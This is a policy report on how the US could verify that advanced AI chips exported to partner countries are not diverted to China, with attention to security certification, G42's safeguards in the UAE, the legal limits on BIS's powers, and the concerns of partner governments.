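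These safeguards may still be too weak against large bribes. A smuggler with $510 million worth of servers, the amount that allegedly went to China in a few weeks of the Super Micro scheme, could offer an inspector far more than the fee for a visit. Grunewald (2025), in *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls*, suggests paying people who report violations, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. In large cases, the commission gives whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of what it collects. At those rates, the $95 million penalty that BIS imposed on the software company Cadence in 2025 would have earned an informant $9.5 million to $28.5 million, which would give a junior auditor or warehouse worker a strong reason to speak up. But BIS would need staff to sort the useful tips from the false ones, and it already has more leads than it can pursue.

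### How a security standard becomes a certificate

Counting chips requires a different kind of expert from judging whether an intruder could steal a model's weights. For security, governments usually rely on a certificate. The process typically runs as follows:

1. The operator decides which rooms, computers and staff the certificate will cover and describes how it meets each requirement.
2. An outside assessor reads the records, interviews staff and tests the safeguards.
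3. Penetration testers attack the system with the operator's permission and report how far they got.
4. A certifier or government official decides whether to approve the system, perhaps with a deadline for fixing minor faults.
5. The operator keeps scanning for weaknesses and reports serious incidents and changes.
6. The assessor returns after a fixed period, or sooner if the system changes substantially.

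If the operator leaves the backup servers out of the description in the first step, the data centre may earn a certificate even though a copy of the weights is stored on an unprotected disk.

If a small team of penetration testers fails to break into a data centre, that is only weak evidence that the data centre meets SL4. A team of five working for three weeks has more resources than an SL2 attacker, but far fewer than an SL4 operation, which might involve 100 people for a year. Assessors can partly compensate by giving the testers a staff password or the system's design, so that they start where a stronger attacker might be after months of work.

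The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (**FedRAMP**) has approved cloud services for US government agencies since 2011. It uses the same NIST catalogue of controls as the SL5 draft. Under the traditional process, the cloud company pays an accredited assessor, whose work includes a penetration test, and an agency official decides whether to accept the remaining risk. The company then reports on weaknesses every month and undergoes a new assessment every year. Other agencies can reuse the result instead of repeating the work.

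Approval has often taken more than a year and can cost millions of dollars. In 2025 the programme began a faster approach called FedRAMP 20x, which replaces much of the paperwork with automated evidence. Senate appropriators welcomed the effort in November 2026 but complained that they had too little detail about its aims and processes, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal*.

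FedRAMP approval doesn't guarantee that a service will withstand hacking by a capable state. In 2023 hackers linked to China read the email of senior American officials, including the Commerce Secretary, on a Microsoft cloud service that had FedRAMP approval. The State Department discovered the intrusion by examining its own logs. An ally that keeps sensitive data in a certified data centre should insist on receiving the logs so it can do the same.

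The US Defense Department created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) because contractors had been declaring their own compliance with its security rules, and many of the declarations were wrong. Companies assess themselves at the first of its three levels. At the second, which has 110 requirements, many companies need an outside assessment every three years and must confirm their compliance each year in between. Government assessors check the third level, which adds 24 requirements, including a penetration test at least once a year.

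The department announced the scheme in 2019, simplified it in 2021 and began putting it into contracts in November 2025. It scheduled the wider requirement for outside assessments at the second level to start on 10 November 2026. It estimated that such an assessment would cost roughly $105,000 for a small company and $118,000 for a larger one, excluding security improvements. It expected more than 76,000 companies to need one, but had authorised no more than about 100 assessment firms when the contract terms took effect. Each firm would have to complete around 250 assessments a year to assess every company within three years.

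A scheme for AI data centres would involve far fewer companies, so it might avoid that queue. But it would need assessors who understand both AI chips and attacks by states, and leading laboratories are trying to hire the same people. CMMC's division of labour would suit RAND's security levels well. Private assessors could certify SL2 and SL3, while governments assessed SL4 and SL5, because assessing those levels depends on secret intelligence about attackers. RAND's levels don't yet have their own certification scheme.

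### Accepting another country's certificate

A data centre in Malaysia might serve American, Japanese and British developers. If each government demanded its own assessment, the operator would pay three times for much the same work and let three sets of outside assessors examine its security. Governments can avoid this through mutual recognition, in which each accepts certificates issued under the others' schemes.

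Under the Common Criteria arrangement, around 30 countries, including the United States, Malaysia and Singapore, recognize each other's security certificates for computer products. Members that issue certificates follow a shared method and periodically examine one another's schemes. But members have to accept certificates only at fairly low levels of assurance or for products tested against a jointly agreed profile, and any member can make an exception for national security. Governments have been much less willing to trust each other's laboratories for their most sensitive systems than for ordinary products.

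The same line makes sense for AI. One country can reasonably accept another's certificate if both use the same standard, name the same class of attacker, let each other observe assessments, share news of break-ins quickly, and can suspend a certificate. The European standard EN 304 223 meets only the first of these conditions, because it doesn't rate attackers.

A more basic problem at SL4 and SL5 is that the host country's intelligence service may be among the attackers the data centre should withstand, so a certificate from the host government can't settle whether the data centre is secure enough. From the host's point of view, the developer's government has a similar conflict, since American assessors might overlook an American way into a system that holds the host's data. Joint assessment by both countries would be slower, but each could check for weaknesses that the other might prefer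 to ignore.

CSIS favours common standards among allies, with easier access to American technology for companies that volunteer for verification. Washington could start with an agreement with a few countries that covers only SL2 or SL3, then repeat some of the partners' assessments to see whether the results match.

### What the AI institutes can do

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute have some of the expertise such a scheme would need. Both are government bodies that test what advanced models can do, including whether those models could help with cyberattacks or weapons. The UK institute also studies how easily users can get around a model's safeguards. Neither body is an export control agency, so they can't license a shipment or force a foreign data centre to admit inspectors. Their testing has relied largely on developers' voluntary cooperation.

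The two institutes would be most useful as independent assessors of how dangerous a model is, provided that developers gave them early access. If both tested the model, a partner government would not have to rely on the developer's home country alone.

CAISI is part of NIST, which, like BIS, belongs to the Commerce Department. It could therefore help BIS write tests for auditors, such as one that tells a working GPU from a replica that forwards messages. CSIS wants NIST to review whether security features on chips are feasible before the government requires them. NIST could also publish the assessment methods, so allies could use them without joining an American scheme.

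None of this would make either institute an inspectorate. Visiting hundreds of data centres a year would take a much larger staff with different skills, and developers might share less with testers who also policed their customers. Funding is also uncertain. *A Bipartisan Bright Spot* (Mondaq, 2026) reports that the House Appropriations Committee's 2027 bill would cut funding by 31% for a group of science agencies that includes NIST, but predicts that the gap between the House and Senate figures will narrow.

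## What does the United Arab Emirates case show?

US officials have described G42, an Abu Dhabi company, as a possible model for guarding American chips abroad. G42 builds data centres and AI systems, and its subsidiary Core42 sells cloud computing. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and a brother of its president. The Emirati government could therefore hardly check G42 independently, though it might be able to do so for an ordinary private data centre.

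### Leaving Chinese suppliers

In 2023 the Biden administration considered G42 a national security risk because of its ties to Chinese companies and government agencies. That November the New York Times published a report on those ties. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said he hadn't finished reading it (Gordon, 2023, *The UAE’s leading AI CEO addresses bombshell New York Times report*). The following week G42 announced that it would drop its Chinese hardware suppliers (Confino, 2023, *‘We cannot work with both sides’*). Semafor reported that G42 built its new data centres entirely with Western hardware and removed Chinese parts from the older ones.

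G42 also had its own reasons to invest in security. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025) traces the company's efforts to the Cloud Act, a 2018 American law that requires US companies to hand over customer data in criminal investigations even if they store it abroad. The UAE saw this law and similar Chinese laws as threats to its control of its own data. G42 therefore developed some of the defences it now uses to reassure the US government partly to protect data from US legal demands.

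In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The deal came with an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. According to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, the agreement sets binding standards for cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and responsible AI.

An intergovernmental assurance is normally a government's own commitment to protect the technology it receives, but this agreement is harder to classify. The embassy describes it as part of a deal between two companies, written in consultation with both governments. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, says the UAE signed it, according to The National. The difference would matter after a violation, because Washington could hold the UAE to its own promise but might have to rely on Microsoft to enforce a contract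 with G42.

Later in 2024 the United States licensed AI chips for a data centre that Microsoft runs in the UAE. Verdict reports that the licence restricted access by people in China, the Chinese government, anyone working for a China-based organisation and people under US sanctions. G42 also obtained licences for Nvidia chips and began installing H100s.

### The 2025 agreements

In May 2025 President Trump and the Emirati president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, unveiled plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. G42 would build the campus, starting with a 1-gigawatt data centre. The two governments agreed to strengthen know-your-customer checks and to reserve the computing power for large American cloud companies and other approved providers, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025).

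The campus was part of a wider framework, the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership. According to KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*, the UAE promised to bring its national security rules closer to America's, to prevent diversion, and to fund data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as its own. The department's four-paragraph announcement, *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, refers to "robust US security standards" without naming any, and gives the two governments 30 days to set up a working group to monitor progress.

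Sources told Reuters that the UAE might import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, but licences came slowly. After officials revised the safeguards, Microsoft received approval in September 2025 for GB300 chips equivalent to 60,400 of Nvidia's older A100s, according to Middle East Online's *Microsoft announces $15.2 billion AI investments in UAE*. In October the US Commerce Department approved exports for other American companies in the UAE, such as Oracle, but reportedly not for G42.

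On 19 November, the Commerce Department allowed G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each, according to its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. Both had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", and BIS would monitor their compliance.

G42's allotment of 35,000 chips is small compared with the plans for the campus. *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (Soliman, 2026) estimates that a gigawatt of computing takes about 500,000 chips, so 35,000 would fill roughly 70 megawatts. The November 2026 rule sets a limit of 12 million TPP for a Chinese customer. A GB300 counts for at least 40,000 TPP, so 300 of them would reach that limit. That is less than 1% of G42's allotment, so checks that overlook 1% of the computing power could miss a violation.

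The UAE's ambassador to Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, announced in May 2026 that the first batch of advanced Nvidia chips had arrived. Since G42 already had H100s, he presumably meant the first batch under the new approvals.

### The Regulated Technology Environment

G42 runs its US-origin chips in what it calls the Regulated Technology Environment (RTE). Al Kaissi says the company designed the RTE as a result of the 2024 assurance agreement, with advice from Microsoft and the US government. Most public details about it come from G42 and from Semafor's reporting.

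The computers that do the AI work are physically separate from the building's other systems, including its cameras and cooling, so an intruder who takes over a badly protected cooling controller should have no route from there to the servers. G42 also encrypts the computing systems to FIPS 140-2, a US government standard for encryption products.

G42 restricts access to the sites and screens customers, staff and visitors. It doesn't allow Chinese nationals to work in the data centres. That rule is easy to enforce by checking passports, but an intelligence service can recruit someone of any nationality, so the quality of the background checks matters more. Software continuously logs activity and checks for anomalies, including changes in computing load that might mean a customer is training a model large enough to raise security concerns.

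G42 says these controls are "aligned" with the principles of NIST SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls that FedRAMP and the draft SL5 standard also use. The catalogue contains hundreds of controls, and an organisation chooses which to apply and how strictly, so "aligned" could describe either strong or weak security. G42's description doesn't include the controls it chose or the result of any outside assessment like FedRAMP's.

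It is also unclear how far the US government has approved the RTE. The day after the November decision, G42 (2025) described the RTE as "approved" under Commerce Department and BIS guidelines. In its own statement, the department doesn't mention the RTE and says only that BIS "is engaging with the companies" about the requirements. BIS may well have examined the RTE closely before it issued licences, but it hasn't published its findings.

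No independent test of the RTE appears to be public. The closest thing to one is Cloud Security Alliance's *G42 Cloud* (2022), in which the industry body lists G42's cloud business at a level that involves a third-party audit. The listing dates from January 2022, more than two years before the Microsoft agreement, so it does not cover the present safeguards.

### The common operating picture

In February 2026 G42 announced a second layer of checks, a "common operating picture" that would let American officials see directly what its US-origin chips were doing. The system is meant to show continuously where the chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised. G42 would verify the chips' location, track computing work cryptographically and set up channels for regulators to ask questions. It offers the system as a blueprint for other members of Pax Silica, a US-led group concerned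 with technology supply chains.

If it works, the system could fill some of the gaps BIS has elsewhere. A live list of chips by serial number would let inspectors draw a random sample, and signed records of each job would help an auditor with compute accounting.

The cryptographic tracking is the least clear part. The embassy says the system tracks every "token" and workload. In AI, a token is a small piece of text that a model reads or writes, so this could mean a signed count of how much text each customer's jobs process. Such a count would be hard to alter afterwards, but it would not reveal who controlled a customer's shell company or whether a chemistry question had a peaceful purpose. An operator might also be able to run a job outside the tracking system, and G42 has published too little about the design for outsiders to judge how hard that would be.

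Accounts of the framework's progress differ. G42 announced an "intent to develop and implement" it. The next day Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, told a House committee that G42 had agreed to build a system that could give American policymakers "total transparency", according to Combs in *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*. On a page updated after July 2026, the embassy says G42 is "piloting" the system but then describes it in the present tense, as though it already covered everything.

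| Measure | Status | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Locked sites, separate systems, screening and logging | In operation, according to G42 | Company statements and press reports; no published test |
| BIS monitoring of the 2025 approvals | Promised in November 2025 | No published conditions or results |
| BIS export control officer in the UAE | In place | Confirmed by BIS |
| Common operating picture | Announced in February 2026; now a pilot, according to the embassy | No published results |
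| Cryptographic tracking of workloads | Planned in February 2026; part of the pilot, according to the embassy | No published design or test |

BIS could run a useful test without revealing any secrets. With the agreement of G42's management, it could disconnect some chips without telling the operators, run an unregistered job, or open an account through a company with a hidden Chinese owner. Officials in Washington could then record which of these appeared on their screens, and how soon.

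### The July 2026 rule

BIS changed the legal basis of the arrangement on 10 July 2026. In the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, it took the UAE off two lists of countries that raise concerns about chemical, biological and missile technology and moved it into Country Group A:5, which includes many of America's closest allies. According to MacTech's *Apple and other companies will have easier access to certain UAE computing* (2026), the UAE is the only member of the group outside the multilateral export control regimes, in which governments coordinate their rules.

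Most countries in group A:5 have no destination-based licence requirement for advanced chips. BIS kept that requirement for the UAE but exempted a list of approved recipients. The same list determines who can use Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), a licence exception that covers many other sensitive goods, including some military items.

| Recipient in the UAE | Advanced AI chips | Other goods under STA |
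|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence | Yes |
| G42 and Core42 | No licence until 6 April 2027 | No |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, X.AI and their subsidiaries | No licence | Yes |
| MGX, an Emirati investment company | Licence needed, but BIS intends to review applications favourably | Only if BIS approves it |
| Everyone else, including state-owned companies and government contractors | Licence needed unless BIS approves them | Only if BIS approves them |

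The exemption applies only if the final recipient and every end user are on the list. If Core42 orders 1,000 chips and plans to hand 100 of them to an unlisted Emirati bank, the exporter needs a licence.

Other companies can ask BIS to add them. The Secretary of Commerce then has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. BIS says it will consider the applicant's record and ability to comply. For comparison, the 2024 programme for trusted data centres also brought in the Defense and Energy departments, which have their own technical experts.

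BIS's separate controls on forbidden uses and users still apply after approval. The November rule's limit on renting to Chinese companies is one of those controls. The rule also kept the exception for preapproved Emirati recipients, as Holland & Knight explain. So G42 can import chips freely, but its suppliers would need a licence if they knew it was renting more than 12 million TPP to restricted companies.

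The July rule weakens the legal basis for G42's safeguards. Its entries for G42 and Core42 contain no security conditions, so they don't require the RTE, an inventory or consent to inspections. The conditions of the 2025 approval presumably still apply to the chips that G42 bought under it, but G42 can now receive new chips without a licence to which BIS could attach conditions. Al Kaissi has said that G42 will keep the RTE in place and that talk of relaxed security is inaccurate. G42 has good commercial reasons to keep its safeguards, since BIS could take it off the list. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) also expects safeguards like G42's to shape what the US government asks of other companies in the region. But the safeguards are now voluntary for new chips, so G42 could change them without BIS's approval.

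### Becoming a US company

G42 and Core42 have licence-free access for 270 days, until 6 April 2027. In its explanation of the rule, BIS says that if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by then, they must apply to keep their status through the same process as other companies. The regulation itself is stricter, because their authorisation expires automatically on that date unless BIS gives notice otherwise, and it doesn't mention becoming a U.S. company. Even if both firms became U.S. companies, they would be wise to get written confirmation from BIS that their authorisation will continue.

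BIS did not define a "US company". EnterpriseAM reports that export control lawyers had never seen such a condition and didn't know how G42 could meet it. Incorporating in an American state might be enough, or G42 might have to sell a majority stake. It might also be able to put its most sensitive operations under a separate American board. Emirati officials have indicated that G42 plans to become mostly American-owned, according to *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. June Park, a political economist at Singapore Management University, expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep the exemption without restructuring.

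American ownership would give US courts and regulators more power over G42, but the chips would remain in Abu Dhabi, with the same guards and under the same local laws. It would also weaken one of G42's main selling points, which is "sovereign AI" for governments that want computing power not subject to foreign law. As a US company, G42 would be subject to American law on access to customer data, and its early security work was partly meant to prevent access under that law.

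### The officials' case

BIS justifies its treatment of the UAE mainly by the country's record as a partner. In *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), the agency cites the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner, its commitment to preventing diversion and its support in the war with Iran, in which it carried out dozens of airstrikes and intercepted hundreds of missiles. BIS also says that the UAE has a working system of export controls and that the BIS officer there cooperates closely with local authorities.

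Helberg told Congress that the UAE works to address concerns Washington raises about Emirati deals involving China. According to The National (2025), David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, argued in May 2025 that a security agreement and a "trust but verify" approach could easily deal with diversion, and that AI hardware was "not like diamonds smuggled in a briefcase". Installed racks on a guarded campus are hard to steal, but a Chinese customer that rents them can use them without moving any hardware.

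Soliman thinks the United States must expand computing capacity overseas to stay ahead of China, and that partners in the Gulf will build on American technology if Washington makes it available. Microsoft and Nvidia made a similar case against the Biden administration's restrictions, warning that allies would turn to Chinese suppliers. Al Otaiba says the Emirates are "not hedging."

The embassy cites older cooperation as evidence that the UAE can be trusted. An Emirati fund helped build up GlobalFoundries, which makes chips for classified American systems, but it makes them in New York and Vermont, so the example is weak evidence about security in Abu Dhabi. A more relevant example is Abu Dhabi's airport, where the UAE lets US customs officers inspect travellers and enforce American law. Letting American officials inspect a data centre full of government records would be a bigger concession,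 but the UAE already allows them to work on its soil.

### The critics' case

Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, objects that being a great partner against Iran doesn't show that the UAE can keep a data centre secure. This is a fair criticism of BIS's reasoning, because airstrikes are good evidence of whose side a government is on but no evidence of how well Core42 screens its technicians.

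The Commerce Department approved the 2025 exports without publishing the security and reporting requirements. People familiar with the approvals declined to describe the requirements to Bloomberg, according to NDTV Profit's *US Approves Sale Of 35,000 AI Chips To UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain*. Even Soliman, who supports the sales, wants the requirements made public so that other companies know what to build. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a floor plan or a list of alarms would help a thief. But BIS could, without making a break-in easier, disclose how often G42 must report and whether inspectors can arrive unannounced.

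Other critics question the motives. Four days before Trump's second inauguration, Sheikh Tahnoon and others agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. Trump later reported receiving $263 million from the sale. Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove said the July rule "smells like it could be an illegal pay-to-play scheme". The White House denies any conflict of interest. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that he had not discussed Emirati chips with the Trump family or World Liberty executives, but his answer did not cover conversations that more senior officials may have had.

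Nobody has shown that the investment bought the chips. The connection still matters for verification, because BIS is the main outside check on G42. An inspector who found chips missing would be reporting it to an administration that Kessler says regards the deal as one of its greatest achievements. The president also profited from a business deal with G42's chairman. An assessor with no stake in the relationship would be more convincing to a sceptical Congress.

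Some of the old ties to China also remain. Park notes that Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund that owns part of G42, still invests in China. That is legal and common among large funds, and it doesn't give Chinese companies access to G42's computers. But it means that G42's 2023 break with China was one company's decision, and other Emirati recipients will need their own checks.

### Humain's narrower approval

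Humain, backed by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, got permission to buy the same number of chips as G42 on the same day, with the same public wording about security. Like G42, it has distanced itself from Chinese suppliers, pledging not to buy equipment from Huawei. But Huawei's cloud service has operated in Saudi Arabia since 2023.

Humain still depends on a licence, which BIS can revoke for a particular product or user, while G42 now has a standing exemption until April. Park tells EnterpriseAM that closer defence ties and the BIS officer in the UAE may help explain the difference, and that it is unclear whether Humain works under similar supervision. She also suggests that timing may have played a part, because the Saudi AI agreement came six months after the Emirati one.

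Humain's weaker status is an advantage for verification, because BIS can require inspections and reports as a condition of each new licence and refuse the next one if Humain doesn't comply. BIS has less flexible leverage over G42, since it would have to end or renew the exemption as a whole. The April deadline gives BIS one clear opportunity to ask for published tests or a right to inspect in return for renewal.

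### Strikes on data centres

In March 2026, during the war with Iran, strikes on two Amazon facilities in the UAE damaged two of the company's data centre zones there. Amazon said in September that it could not restore access to data that customers had kept only in one of the zones. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked another Amazon data centre, in Bahrain, because it helped American military intelligence.

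A perfect audit the day before would not have protected these buildings. Operators can spend up to 5% of construction costs on advanced security, according to consultants cited by EnterpriseAM, but fences and vehicle barriers don't stop missiles. The partnership that earned the UAE its chips also increases the danger, because joining the war made the country more of a target and hosting American computing gives an enemy more to aim at. BIS praised the UAE's part in the war when it announced the July rule, but its explanation of the rule doesn't discuss attacks on data centres.

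An attack can also stop the checks from working. Chips without power can't respond to a location check, and rescue crews may have to enter secure rooms without an escort. If a burned-out hall held 5,000 chips and an inspector finds only 4,600 damaged ones, the inspector may have to decide whether the fire destroyed the other 400 or somebody took them. Operators could prepare by keeping an up-to-date inventory abroad and agreeing in advance who will guard and count the wreckage.

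The usual protection against losing a site is to keep a copy somewhere else. A company like Amazon can move work to its data centres in other countries, but a government that runs its own computers has fewer choices. One is a "digital embassy", where a state keeps data in another country but under the state's own laws. Estonia has stored copies of core government databases in Luxembourg this way since 2019, and Luxembourg's officials can't enter without Estonia's permission. No Gulf state has a digital embassy yet. If the UAE put American chips in one, an inspector might need consent from both the UAE and the host country, though the host would have no right to look inside.

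## Why is it hard to check inside another country, even a friendly one?

US export rules apply to a chip wherever it goes, but US officials don't have the same powers abroad as they do at home. A BIS agent with a warrant can search a warehouse in Texas, but in Johor the agent needs the Malaysian government's permission to work and the company's permission to enter. Avellar and Grunewald quote the US government's summary of its position, "the law follows the goods", but they think following the goods through foreign companies may be impractical unless the governments have formally agreed to cooperate.

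Friendly governments often consent to checks. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said on 17 November that his government can facilitate US checks on companies there, according to The Straits Times' *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*. He also said that Singapore doesn't enforce other countries' export controls. BIS officers visited Megaspeed in June 2025 to check compliance with US law, while Singapore's police were investigating possible false declarations under Singaporean law. A company that sent chips to China with truthful paperwork could break US law without committing the offence that Singapore's police were investigating.

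When a foreign government prevents an end-use check, BIS can penalize the company that was due to be checked, even if the company would gladly have let the inspectors in. Under a timetable set in October 2022, BIS could start putting the company on its Unverified List after 60 days, and on the Entity List after another 60. That December, it took 25 Chinese companies off the Unverified List because China's government had allowed the checks, and moved nine Russian companies to the Entity List because Russia's government had prevented them.

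### Licences, contracts and government agreements

A supplier's government can also arrange access before it needs it.

| | Who makes the promise | What it can secure | Remedy if broken | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence condition | The exporter and the recipients named in the licence | Inventories, regular reports, consent to visits | BIS can fine them, revoke the licence or refuse the next one | Doesn't bind the host government |
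| Contract | The buyer or data centre | Audits by the seller, access to logs, limits on resale | The seller can sue or stop deliveries | BIS isn't a party, and local law may override it |
| Agreement between governments | The host government | Entry for officials, customs records, help from local police | Protest, or withdrawal of trade benefits | The host may have to change its own law first |

If BIS suspects that 500 chips have left the imaginary data centre in Johor, a licence condition gives the operator a strong reason to let inspectors in. If the operator still refuses, BIS can stop its next delivery but can't force its way in. Malaysian police could force entry if they suspected an offence under Malaysian law and their government wanted to help. An agreement between the two governments could secure that help in advance.

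Most purchases in the closest allied countries need no licence, so BIS has to rely there on contracts it didn't sign or on the host government's goodwill.

### Does BIS have the power to regulate chip rental?

BIS gets its powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers exports, re-exports and transfers of items. Renting out computing power doesn't move an item, and BIS long treated it as outside its rules. BIS supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend its powers to rentals. The House of Representatives passed the bill 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026), but the Senate has not passed it. If the bill does not become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

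A 2024 summary of an earlier version of the bill, EIN Presswire's *H.R. 8152, Remote Access Security Act*, said BIS was "not authorized" under its regulations at the time to require licences or impose penalties when foreigners used technology remotely.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has a reasonable reply. In the November rule, it presents the new control as a "logical extension" of existing limits on what buyers may do with American hardware. Its regulations have long treated a change of end use within a country as a transfer. On this view, BIS is regulating the chip, and renting it to a Chinese company is a forbidden use, much as weapons work would be. An agency can also ask Congress to confirm a power it already has.

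The argument is strongest for new shipments, when the supplier knows about the Chinese tenant before shipping the chips. It is weaker for an operator that lawfully bought its chips in 2024 and signs a Chinese tenant in 2027, because only the user of the chips changes. A court could uphold the rule for new shipments and reject it for chips the operator already owns.

It may be a long time before a company challenges the rule in court. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) from the general law that companies normally use to challenge agency rules. A company would have to argue that BIS had acted entirely outside its powers, or raise the point when defending itself against a penalty. The operators that would gain most from a challenge also need BIS to approve their next order. Meanwhile, Washington is asking host governments to help enforce a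 rule that American lawyers consider open to challenge.

### Why a partner might say no

Governments object to being told what to do on their own territory, even when they agree with the aim. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking machines or face US curbs. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, responded that "controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed", according to The Straits Times' *EU urges US against move to restrict chip sales*. He was defending the Dutch machine maker ASML, but a government could make the same objection to inspections it had no part in designing.

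Some data centres also do secret work for the host government. The Singaporean telecoms company Singtel runs a service called RE:AI, mainly for public bodies and research agencies. The Business Times' *US chip curbs could give American data centre operators an edge* reports that Singtel will work with the government to get licences under the new rules. If BIS attached inspections to those licences, American officials might enter rooms where Singapore's ministries process their data. Even without seeing any data, they could learn how much computing a ministry uses and where its machines are. The host could reduce the risk by keeping defence work in a separate building. It could also have its own officials read out serial numbers while the inspectors wait outside, but the inspectors would then have to trust the people they are checking.

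A partner may suspect that inspectors are gathering intelligence, and it can't easily rule this out, because information that helps an inspector, such as a rack map or a list of security staff, would also help a spy. A later US administration could also use a complete register of the partner's chips to identify exactly what to cut off if the two countries fell out.

The fear of being cut off has some basis. In June 2026 the US government ordered the AI developer Anthropic to suspend access to its most advanced models for foreigners, including people in allied countries. Insider.gr's *Κομισιόν* reports that Anthropic said it would abruptly disable the models for all users. The European Commission said such measures shouldn't discriminate against partners and allies, and called the episode another example of why Europe needs more technological sovereignty. Earlier, in August 2025, BIS ended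 the validated end user status of foreign-owned chip factories in China, including those of South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix, and gave them 120 days to get licences instead.

European leaders also worry that Washington could change any part of its policy in a deal with China, according to the Atlantic Council's *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security*, written before the EU joined the US-led group Pax Silica. This makes long-term promises harder to trust. A partner that accepts ten years of inspections in return for chips might stop receiving the chips after two.

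### Privacy and data laws

A data centre may be unable to answer an American supplier's questions without breaking a contract or a law. Most Malaysian operators have confidentiality agreements with their clients, according to Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research quoted in The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb* (2026). Some operators also know little about who uses the chips, because they rent out only space, power and cooling, and the client installs its own servers.

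In Europe, data protection law can be an obstacle. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a foreign agency's order to hand over personal data isn't enforceable unless it rests on an international agreement, although other grounds for sending the data may exist. A customer file can contain personal data such as passport copies and the home addresses of a company's owners. If BIS demanded such a file from an operator in Frankfurt, the operator could face a US penalty for refusing or a European penalty for complying.

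BIS worsened this conflict in November. Its 2024 programme made an exception for operators whose local law forbade them to list their customers, but the new rule treats a data centre that can't provide information the same as one that refuses to.

Most of the conflict is avoidable. Serial numbers, chip counts and electricity readings usually contain no personal data. An operator could tell its supplier that a customer's ultimate parent company is headquartered in Seoul without sending anyone's passport. Investigators who need the names behind a suspicious company could ask the host country's authorities, who can demand those names under local law. This is slower and works only if the authorities respond.

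### What a partner could fairly ask for

Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told Parliament on 1 December that the country doesn't know who is importing Nvidia's AI chips and that he had asked the United States for a list, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. Customs officers want the list so they can notice if the equipment leaves again. Providing it would take BIS little work, since it will now get most of the names from licence applications and exporters' monthly reports. Exporters may object that the list contains business secrets, but BIS could share it in confidence.

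Singapore's authorities asked Super Micro for help investigating Megaspeed but received very little information about the servers Megaspeed had declared. The digital development minister, Josephine Teo, explained this in CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions*. The authorities began investigating in February 2025 and realised only around June, when BIS asked to inspect Megaspeed, that BIS was also interested in the company. BIS had opened its own investigation in 2024. If it had told Singapore earlier, the two governments might have been able to compare the American sales records with Singapore's customs declarations while the servers were still moving.

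A partner could also fairly ask for:

- a host official at every inspection, and a copy of the findings
- a written limit on which US agencies may see the results
- the evidence behind an accusation, and time to answer it, before any penalty
- the same checks for American-owned data centres on its territory
- continued repairs and software updates for chips at sites that have passed their checks

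The last of these would address the fear of a cut-off, but it is the hardest to guarantee. One administration can't stop the next from changing export rules, and Congress can override both, so a stock of spare parts inside the partner's country would be worth more than a promise to send them.

### Responses to the 2026 rules

Malaysia has chosen to comply. "Whoever is willing to comply, comply, then you can buy the chip," Johari said in Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*. The government plans to inform all 117 approved data centre projects of the requirements once Washington officially explains them. It has also promised to tell operators not to host or serve the companies BIS blacklisted.

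The planned law on disclosing GPU imports and electricity use would exempt GPUs that aren't under US export controls, which makes it harder to check reported chips against electricity use. If an operator reports 10,000 H100s, which need about 7 megawatts before cooling, but the building draws 15 megawatts, the operator could say that uncontrolled chips account for the rest, and an inspector would have to go and check. The government could close this gap by asking for the total power of all other equipment, without a list of equipment models.

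The disclosure duty will take time, as the Digital Ministry expects to put its data centre bill before Parliament in 2027. The Jakarta Post reports that the trade ministry doesn't yet have details of operators' Chinese customers. Tan wants a confidential reporting system so the authorities can identify the affected data centres without exposing commercial secrets. A legal duty to report would also help operators answer clients who cite a confidentiality clause.

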